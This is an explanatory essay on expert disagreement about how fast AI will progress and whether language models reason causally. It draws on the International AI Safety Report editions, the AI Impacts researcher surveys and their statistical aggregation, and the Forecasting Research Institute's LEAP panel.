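# Expert disagreement about the pace of AI progress and about causal reasoning in AI models

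## The two disagreements and why they are connected

Specialists disagree about how fast general-purpose AI will improve and about whether recent systems have got any better at reasoning about cause and effect. General-purpose AI is AI that can do many kinds of task. In practice the term mostly covers large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and the agents that developers build on them.

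In May 2024, an international group of 75 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described both disagreements in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The report found support among experts for slow, rapid and extremely rapid advances, even in the near future. It also described a dispute among researchers over whether larger models and training sets had brought any progress in causal reasoning.

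The web page for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which went up on 17 May 2024, lists the two disagreements next to each other among nine takeaways. The British government commissioned the report, which began as a project at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A writing group under Bengio had about six months to draft the text from existing research, and a panel with nominees from thirty countries, the EU and the UN then commented on it. Bengio kept companies out at this stage to avoid conflicts of interest. Panel members could have their objections printed at the back, but only the Irish member, Ciarán Seoighe, did. He did not comment on either disagreement, but he found the tone too negative and wanted more on society and human rights.

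Some experts in the text thought a slowdown "by far most likely", and others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Bengio doesn't say what proportion held each view, because the text is a synthesis of research. Those numbers have to come from surveys of AI researchers.

He defines general-purpose AI broadly, as any model that can do a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do them, so both a chatbot and a model of protein structures can count. This requires much less than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a possible future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

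### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. During training it receives, say, the first 500 words of an encyclopaedia article and guesses the 501st. Its guesses are random at first, but an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model after each guess, and over trillions of words the guesses become good. Developers then train the model further on examples and human ratings so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.

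"Scaling" means training models the same way with more computing power and text. In 2024 Bengio estimated that developers were using about four times more computing power and two and a half times more data each year. Developers like scaling because it improves next-word prediction along a smooth curve. Forecasting which skills will come with better predictions, and when, is much harder.

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train one by having a model attempt many problems and reinforcing the approaches that lead to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was an early and prominent example. It scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for the company's earlier GPT-4o (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

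An agent is a model with extra software that lets it browse the web, run code, create files, and work through many steps towards a goal with little human oversight.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Scores can rise very fast. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the best systems went from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% three years later. But benchmarks are stand-ins for the work people care about, and a high score doesn't always mean a system can do that work well. In an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that top models could solve over 60% of a well-known set of real software problems. In a simulated small software firm, the best agents finished only 30% of 175 workplace tasks. A model may also have seen the test questions during training, in which case its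 score overstates its ability.

### Causing and going together

Fires that draw more fire engines end in more damage, because the size of the fire drives both. Anyone with a city's fire records could predict the damage well from the number of engines sent. But sending fewer engines would not save buildings, since the fire would burn longer.

Causal reasoning means getting the question about sending fewer engines right. It asks what would happen if somebody acted, which a record of what usually goes together does not settle. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes this distinction the first step of a ladder of causal questions.)

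People understandably worry about language models here, because their basic training is in prediction and the fire records are enough for prediction. But people often write about causes, and a model's training data probably includes several explanations of puzzles like this one. A correct answer is therefore hard to interpret, since the model may have worked it out or may be repeating one of those explanations. Bengio raised the same worry in 2024, cautioning that a model can appear to reason correctly about the world without having identified the causal basis for its answer.

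### From missing abilities to slow progress

Sceptics said current systems lacked four abilities: causal reasoning, common sense, abstraction from limited data (finding the rule behind a handful of examples), and flexible predictive world models. A world model is an internal representation of how a situation works, which lets a system predict the results of different actions. These four abilities are the "fundamental challenges" of the 2024 text, and they connect the dispute about causal reasoning to the dispute about pace.

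As Bengio sets it out, the sceptics' argument has two premises:

1. AI systems built by present methods lack these abilities.
2. More scale will not supply them.

If both hold, AI can't match people in every area without new ideas. Major conceptual breakthroughs are rare, and nobody can schedule them. Even after someone makes one, existing infrastructure and developers' habits can delay its use. So reaching that level could take many years.

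The sceptics had evidence for the first premise. Models often did well on familiar problems but poorly on new ones, which suggested that they relied at least partly on memorised patterns. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" could not always answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?", though a person who knew that fact normally could.

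The second premise is harder to support, because it is about models that nobody has built yet. Optimists could point to earlier limits that scale had removed. In 2019 the leading language model, GPT-2, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph and sometimes failed to count to ten. Five years later, models wrote short programs and summarised long documents. The optimists Bengio describes expected to need "perhaps moderate conceptual innovations" as well as much more computing power, so part of the disagreement is about how large the missing idea is.

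Even if both premises are true, the argument also assumes that new ideas will come slowly. They might come quickly, especially if AI systems start doing a good share of the research. Progress could also be slow even if the premises are false. A method that could in principle reach human level by scaling still needs data, chips, electricity and money, and a shortage of any of them could slow it down. The two disputes are therefore related but separate, and someone can believe that models reason well about causes and still expect slow progress over the next decade.

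### How later editions changed the wording

The full report, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts. This time companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed it, although the UK government states on the report's web page that industry had no influence over the content.

Bengio kept the statement about pace and strengthened it slightly, writing that the available evidence, as well as expert opinion, supported each of the three speeds. The statement about causal reasoning no longer appears in the key findings or in the summary's account of capabilities. The summary's examples of what scaling might not fix are unreliability in the physical world and on long computer tasks. Causal reasoning still appears later in the document, on a list of things that critics think deep learning, the method behind all these models, cannot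 get from scale alone.

One passage in that edition connects the two disputes more closely than anything in the 2024 text. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, but before publication OpenAI shared early results from o3, a new reasoning model, and Bengio, the chair, added a note about them. The model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that the pace of advances might stay high or even accelerate. He was using the same link between abilities and pace as the sceptics, who expect slower progress because they think models lack abilities like this one. However, the test measured abstraction, and a system could pass it and still be poor at causal questions. Bengio also noted that nothing was yet public about how o3 did on real-world work.

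By October 2025 the question had widened to whether the new models' gains reflect "genuine reasoning ability". Bengio and colleagues described this debate without mentioning causal reasoning by name. They cited a study in which reasoning models failed beyond a certain complexity, even with enough computing power to continue. In other work, performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the benchmark questions. In a footnote, they say they use "reasoning" and "think" for observable changes in how models process information, and leave open whether models reason in a deeper sense.

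The statement about pace changed most in the February 2026 edition. Between now and 2030, write Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. This looks like the old trio of slow, rapid and extremely rapid, but it differs in a few ways:

- The yardstick is now the current rate of progress. That rate was already fast, so the middle option means several more years of rapid improvement.
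- The forecast has an end date, 2030.
- The outer options come with possible causes. Shortages of data or energy could slow things down, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate them.
- The writers give the range as their own judgement of what is plausible, where the 2024 text had presented a split among experts.

The 2026 summary calls capabilities "jagged", meaning that leading systems manage some hard tasks but fail at easier ones, such as counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from a simple mistake in a long piece of work. It does not list causal reasoning among these failures. That omission doesn't settle the disagreement, because none of these summaries reports a finding that models had learned to reason about causes. But the kind of weakness highlighted did change. A tester can watch a model miscount objects, but has to infer a lack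 of causal reasoning from many different failures.

Reasoning models also make the second premise harder to state precisely. When the interim report came out in May 2024, researchers were already looking for ways to get slower, more deliberate reasoning out of existing models, and o1 arrived four months later. If this counts as a new idea, then new ideas do not always take many years, and the inference from "needs new ideas" to "slow" looks weaker. It could also count as another kind of scaling, since these models improve when they use more computing power on each problem. In that case, "more scale" covers more than the sceptics meant when they said it would not be enough. Neither interpretation shows that reasoning models have acquired the missing abilities.

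### Three meanings of "pace"

People who argue about the pace of AI progress often mean different things by "pace". They may mean how fast capabilities improve, when some milestone will arrive, or how fast AI spreads through the economy.

Benchmarks track the rise of capabilities. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, is a set of more than 2,500 expert-written questions across over 100 subjects. According to Bengio and colleagues, models from early 2024 answered fewer than 5% of them correctly, and by August 2025 the best model answered about 26%. In the 2024 text, "slow", "rapid" and "extremely rapid" describe the speed of this rise.

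Most surveys and forecasting panels ask when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That date depends heavily on whichever necessary ability comes last, so scores could rise quickly on nearly every benchmark while the milestone stayed far off because one ability was missing. The sceptics' argument is about pace in this sense. It concerns human-level performance, so rapid gains on benchmarks do not refute it by themselves. Such gains start to count against it when the benchmark tests one of the abilities the sceptics say is missing.

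The spread of AI through the economy depends on how many people and firms adopt it and what they change after adopting it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the rate was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that headline figures for jobs and wages had changed little, even though about half of the professional software developers in one large survey were using AI tools every day.

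## Surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey of opinion on the pace of AI. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run it four times with nearly the same questions. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of the fourth round, from December 2024.

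The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 the venues were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 Grace's team added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 round, the team found working email addresses for 18,459 authors, and 15% of them answered at least one question, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). After a pilot that compared paid and unpaid invitations, the team offered everyone $50.

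Each respondent sees only a randomly selected part of the questionnaire, so some questions get fewer answers than others. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the main question about human-level AI and 774 answered a related one about jobs. Respondents skipped few of the questions they saw, though some readers inferred otherwise from the smaller numbers. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Because the selection is random, each small group should hold roughly the same opinions as the whole. If two groups get different wordings of a question and give different answers, the wording is therefore the likely cause.

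### Two ways to ask for a date

The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half estimate the chance that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent therefore gives three points on a curve of probability against time.

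The two methods produced different curves, though they would have produced the same one if respondents had a settled curve in mind. In the 2023 answers, the median respondent given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 20 years away. Among respondents given fixed years, the median chance was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) combined the answers within each group and reported a 50% point of 17 years for fixed probabilities and 34 years for fixed years.

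A change in wording that makes no logical difference doubled the predicted waiting time. The published forecasts pool both groups, so the headline date falls between two quite different answers.

### What the surveys found

The pooled 2023 forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 forecast, those dates were 2029 and 2060. Respondents also forecast the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 forecast for this was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

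| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Wording can't easily explain the change, because both surveys used the same two framings, and even the framing that produced later dates in 2023 gave an earlier date than the pooled 2022 forecast. The 2023 survey also added four publication venues to the original two, but this probably didn't cause the change, since respondents from the new and original venues had similar opinions.

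Forecasts for nearer and more specific tasks moved much less. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay, and on average the 50% date came forward by one year. For 11 of the tasks it moved later, and of the 18 tasks that also appeared in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The smaller average change is partly due to scale, since a task that is five years away can't come 13 years closer.

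Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it and projecting that rate forward. For example, someone who had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years would have twenty years to go. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation. This method assumes a constant rate of progress, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

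The 2024 results came out in September 2026, with a subtitle describing advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Respondents had answered 21 months earlier, in the month OpenAI announced o3, so they had seen little or nothing of what reasoning models would do over the next two years.

### How far apart individual researchers are

A date like 2047 suggests a group of people who more or less agree, and they do not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the individual answers from 2023. These are his figures for HLMI, where the outer columns mark the answers that 15% of respondents fell below and 15% exceeded:

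| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Some researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and others gave it the same chance only by 2073 or later. The table leaves out the most extreme 15% of answers at each end, so these forecasts are not outliers. Researchers' forecasts had not moved closer together since the previous survey. The 2023 survey has a narrower margin of error only because its larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average.

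Opinion about full automation is even more divided. Adamczewski found that the probabilities implied by respondents' answers for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe almost no respondent's view.

Another question in the survey comes close to the 2024 report's "extremely rapid" progress. It presents the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people asked in 2023, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% called it about even, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Bengio was therefore right to describe a real split, since neither those who find the argument likely nor those who find it unlikely are a small minority.

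In all three surveys up to 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. It isn't clear why.

### Why tasks and jobs get such different dates

In the 2023 forecasts, full automation of jobs comes 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because a job is made up of tasks (or is itself one large task), so machines that can do every task can do every job.

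No individual contradicted themselves here, because each person got only one of the two questions. But the draw was random, so the two groups should have had the same opinions about AI. Something in the questions must have produced the gap, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what. They point to a few differences:

- Respondents may not think of a job as a collection of tasks. "Surgeon" could bring to mind responsibility and judgement that don't appear on any list of what a surgeon does.
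- The job question came at the end of a series. People first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go, and date that too.
- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

I think the second difference could matter a lot, because it makes people picture the hardest case just before they answer.

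 Giving the HLMI group the same series of questions first would be a simple test.

Whatever the cause, the gap between the two dates is larger than any change from one survey to the next. Most researchers probably have no date in mind until they are asked, and the date they then work out depends on what the question makes them think about. In the same month, the same population gave one date that makes progress sound fast and another that makes it sound slow. Adamczewski found evidence that the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, has been reported far more widely, so people who know the survey only from the news have mostly heard that one.

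### How thousands of answers become one curve

The analysts turn each person's three points into a curve that gives a probability for every year, then combine the curves into a forecast.

For the first step, Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves determined by two numbers. They chose the two numbers that brought the curve closest to the three points. Two numbers can't always match three points, so some curves miss. In one bad case, a respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

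The second step matters much more. If three hypothetical respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 5%, the mean is (90 + 30 + 5) / 3, or about 42%, and the median, the middle answer, is 30%. Repeating the calculation for every year produces a mean curve and a median curve, which can reach 50% in quite different years.

If the most sceptical of the three lowers their estimate tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, the mean falls only from 42% to 40%, and the median stays at 30%. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to such changes. This method converts each chance into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the cube root (for three people) and converts the result back into a chance. It gives 37% for the original three estimates and 21% after the change. However, it fails on the real survey because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and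 a single 0% makes the whole result zero.

Averaging the years is more obviously misleading than averaging the probabilities. A few respondents gave enormous numbers, so the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Grace's team used the mean of the probabilities. Adamczewski used the median, and also merged the questions about tasks and jobs into one forecast. The table compares the years in which each version reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance. (His rerun of the original method puts the 50% date for full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

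| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast is later than the HLMI forecast at first and slightly earlier at the end. This is typical of the median, which gives less weight than the mean to a minority with extreme views. People who expect HLMI very soon raise the mean probability for early dates, and people who think it nearly impossible even by later dates lower the mean for those dates.

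Adamczewski acknowledges that there is little basis for the choice. He rates the numerical effect of using the median as high and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He is somewhat more confident about merging the two questions, which at least stops people from picking whichever date they prefer. But merging does not explain why the answers differ, and neither question produced the merged date of 2073.

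His firmest recommendation is to show the range of opinion. In his analysis, the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation of tasks or jobs by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. If there is room for only one sentence, he would give the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance and leave out the 50% date. That seems right, because the 50% date depends heavily on decisions that the respondents never saw.

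### Whether scaling is enough, and whether to slow down

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence.

In this survey, 76% of respondents accepted the second premise of the sceptics' argument, that more scale will not supply the missing abilities. They did not necessarily expect slow progress, since someone who expected the missing idea to be found within ten years would belong to both the 76% and the early half of the HLMI forecasts. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether reasoning models count as a current approach.

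In a more recent survey, more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle reported in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

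The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the rise from 35% to more than half is only a rough sign that opinion has changed. Support for slowing down suggests that many researchers now take fast progress seriously, since they would have little reason to slow something they expected to stall. But it is not a forecast, and a researcher could also support a slowdown because of the harm that existing systems do.

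### Does the sample represent the field?

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%. A reader who commented on the survey suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently.

Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the final page. She argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, and notes that a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. That comparison is reassuring about her team's effort, but a sample can still be biased when the response rate is typical.

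Her better evidence comes from looking up details of people who did not respond. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee. They tend to expect HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower participation would make the forecast earlier. Those with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part, so the survey somewhat under-represents the most established researchers.

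Some people skip the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In 2024 the team gave people a link to explain why they were refusing. Only 12 used it, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace thinks such motives are unlikely to account for even 10% of non-respondents.

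If these 10% all expected HLMI later than the median respondent did, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the true median would sit at about the 55th percentile of the answers received. That shift is small compared with the effects of question wording. But the calculation depends on the second assumption, which nobody can check without knowing the opinions of 15,000 people who never replied. Matching respondents and non-respondents on citations and education helps only to the extent that those traits correlate with opinions about AI.

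### Do the questions push people towards an answer?

Dietterich objected that many questions take the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. The questions about HLMI's consequences do begin with that assumption. The assumption is less of a problem for the questions about dates, because respondents who got the fixed-years version could enter 0%, and many did for the ten-year question.

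Sceptics may find the fixed-probabilities version harder to answer. Respondents estimate how many years will pass before HLMI is 90% likely, and a person who thinks the answer is "never" has no natural way to say so. Some of the enormous numbers in the data may be attempts to say "never". If milder sceptics felt pushed to name a year within their lifetimes, that could be one reason why fixed probabilities give earlier dates.

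AI Impacts deals with wording effects by asking in several ways, reporting the differences, and keeping the questions the same from one survey to the next. This makes the trend fairly trustworthy, because a wording that adds fifteen years to everyone's answer in 2022 probably adds about as many in 2023, so the change between the two surveys is about the same. The estimates themselves are less trustworthy. Averaging a group that says 17 years with one that says 34 gives a number in between, but nothing in the survey shows which group was closer to the truth, or that the truth lies between them.

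### Can AI researchers forecast AI?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Grace adds that the answers vary so widely that most respondents must be fairly far off. She considers the forecasts rough estimates, but still better than the unspoken guesses policymakers would otherwise rely on.

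Recent experience gives the researchers some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts underestimated progress, but they did better than superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. If experts usually underestimate progress, the dates in the surveys may be too late. But 18 months of progress is only weak evidence about dates as distant as 2047.

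## Panels that forecast repeatedly

AI Impacts invites whoever has published recently, so each of its surveys has a different group of respondents, and nobody can score a forecast about 2047 for another two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP partly avoids both problems because it gives the same people five or six questions about once a month, and many of the questions will have an answer within a few years. The institute calls each round a wave and plans to continue for at least three years.

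### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three waves. At least one wave was completed by 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions. Most earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in geopolitical tournaments, not by predicting technology. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public, many of whom had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies.

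Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The prizes use proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. One such rule penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and answers *p* has an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0.7. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the best explanations win prizes.

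The panel has its own problems with representation. Murphy's team listed about 4,000 experts, and about 280 of them took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs were under-represented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for such differences barely changed the results, though it can't correct for differences in opinion that nobody measured. The number of experts completing each wave also fell, by 23% between the first and second waves and then by only 4%.

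For many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess, so analysts can separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. If every expert says that AI will assist with somewhere between 10% and 30% of work hours, the spread in forecasts comes from shared uncertainty, whereas if half are sure of 10% and half are sure of 30%, it comes from disagreement. The variance of the pooled forecast equals the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between their means. Across the first three waves, disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variance and individual uncertainty for 49%.

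### Three scenarios for 2030

The first wave, in summer 2025, included the question closest to the dispute about pace. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover what AI can do about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.
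- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It does almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and automated laboratories help researchers improve solar cells quickly.
- **Rapid:** AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures independently.

In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for the moderate one. They contrasted the 23% with predictions from company leaders, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

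The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Readers of the paper noticed that this is a forecast of a vote share, which can be very different from a probability.

Suppose one panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 5% to choose it anyway. On average she expects 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%, to choose it. A second panellist is certain that AI will end up between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that 22% of the panel will call this "rapid". Both give the same forecast of 22%, although only the first thinks a clearly rapid outcome is possible.

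The first panellist could also reasonably have answered 5%, the vote share she considers most likely. The institute scores this question by squared error, which rewards the average of 22%, but few people would work that out after reading three pages of scenarios. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

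By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself, arguing that they can score forecasts against a future vote, whereas nobody could objectively settle which scenario had come true. They also argued that the format separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what that person expects colleagues to conclude.

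The corrected description is accurate, but it is still unclear which question each panellist was answering. This may have had little effect on the result. If panellists expect nearly everyone to recognise rapid progress when it happens, and hardly anyone to report it when it doesn't, the vote share they forecast will be close to the probability they assign to rapid progress, as in the first example. Still, the 23% figure is a poor basis for fine comparisons.

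### No option for a standstill

Critics also objected that panellists had to divide their answer among three scenarios, with no "none of these" option. The slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can plan and book a family holiday. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 still had to put that forecast under the slow scenario. The label "slow" may also have led people to treat this scenario as the least progress possible.

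One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. He agreed that the paper should make this clearer. He added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while some of the critics thought it would not reach it by 2030.

This defence works for the survey question but not for the original paper's summary of the answers. Murphy and colleagues described the 28% as the chance that progress would plateau near current levels. The slow scenario includes several abilities that many people thought AI lacked in 2025, so an answer of "slow" could mean a standstill or several years of useful improvement. The 28% can't, then, be read as support for the view that progress will stop.

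A related survey used similar scenarios with other respondents. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

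Karger and colleagues report these figures as probabilities, but they say that participants judged which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so the answers depend partly on how participants expected the experts to vote. The economists' 14% is lower than LEAP's 23%, but this doesn't show that expectations fell, because the respondents were different.

### The eighth wave

LEAP asked directly about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system must meet these conditions:

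- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

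It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts give AGI an even chance. The date leaves out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes this century. Multiplying the figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is probably in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions do not have to belong to the same person.)

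LEAP's forecast of 2050 is also not directly comparable with the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023 for high-level machine intelligence. The researchers' milestone includes physical tasks as well, which makes it harder. LEAP's milestone could come later because machines must outperform a very good professional in every office occupation, and a majority of panellists must agree that they have.

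The forecasts for software are much earlier. LEAP asked about time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. A new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

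Experts expect AI to be able to do a day's programming about twenty years before it can beat good professionals in every office job. The two forecasts are consistent because the second milestone includes even the office job that is hardest for AI.

### What people changed their minds about

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists rated that impact on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which runs up to 10. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

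Expectations rose over about nine months among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average went from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

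The same people answered again, so new recruits cannot explain the rise, as they might in a survey with a fresh sample. The movement was modest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than a level, and 11% went down by more than a level. Impact also depends on adoption, so someone could raise this forecast without expecting capabilities to improve faster.

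### Differences between the groups

In the first three waves, the public usually expected less progress than experts. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. The public predicted less progress in 71% of them and more in 21%. But the typical gap was small. If nobody gave identical answers, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 times in 100.

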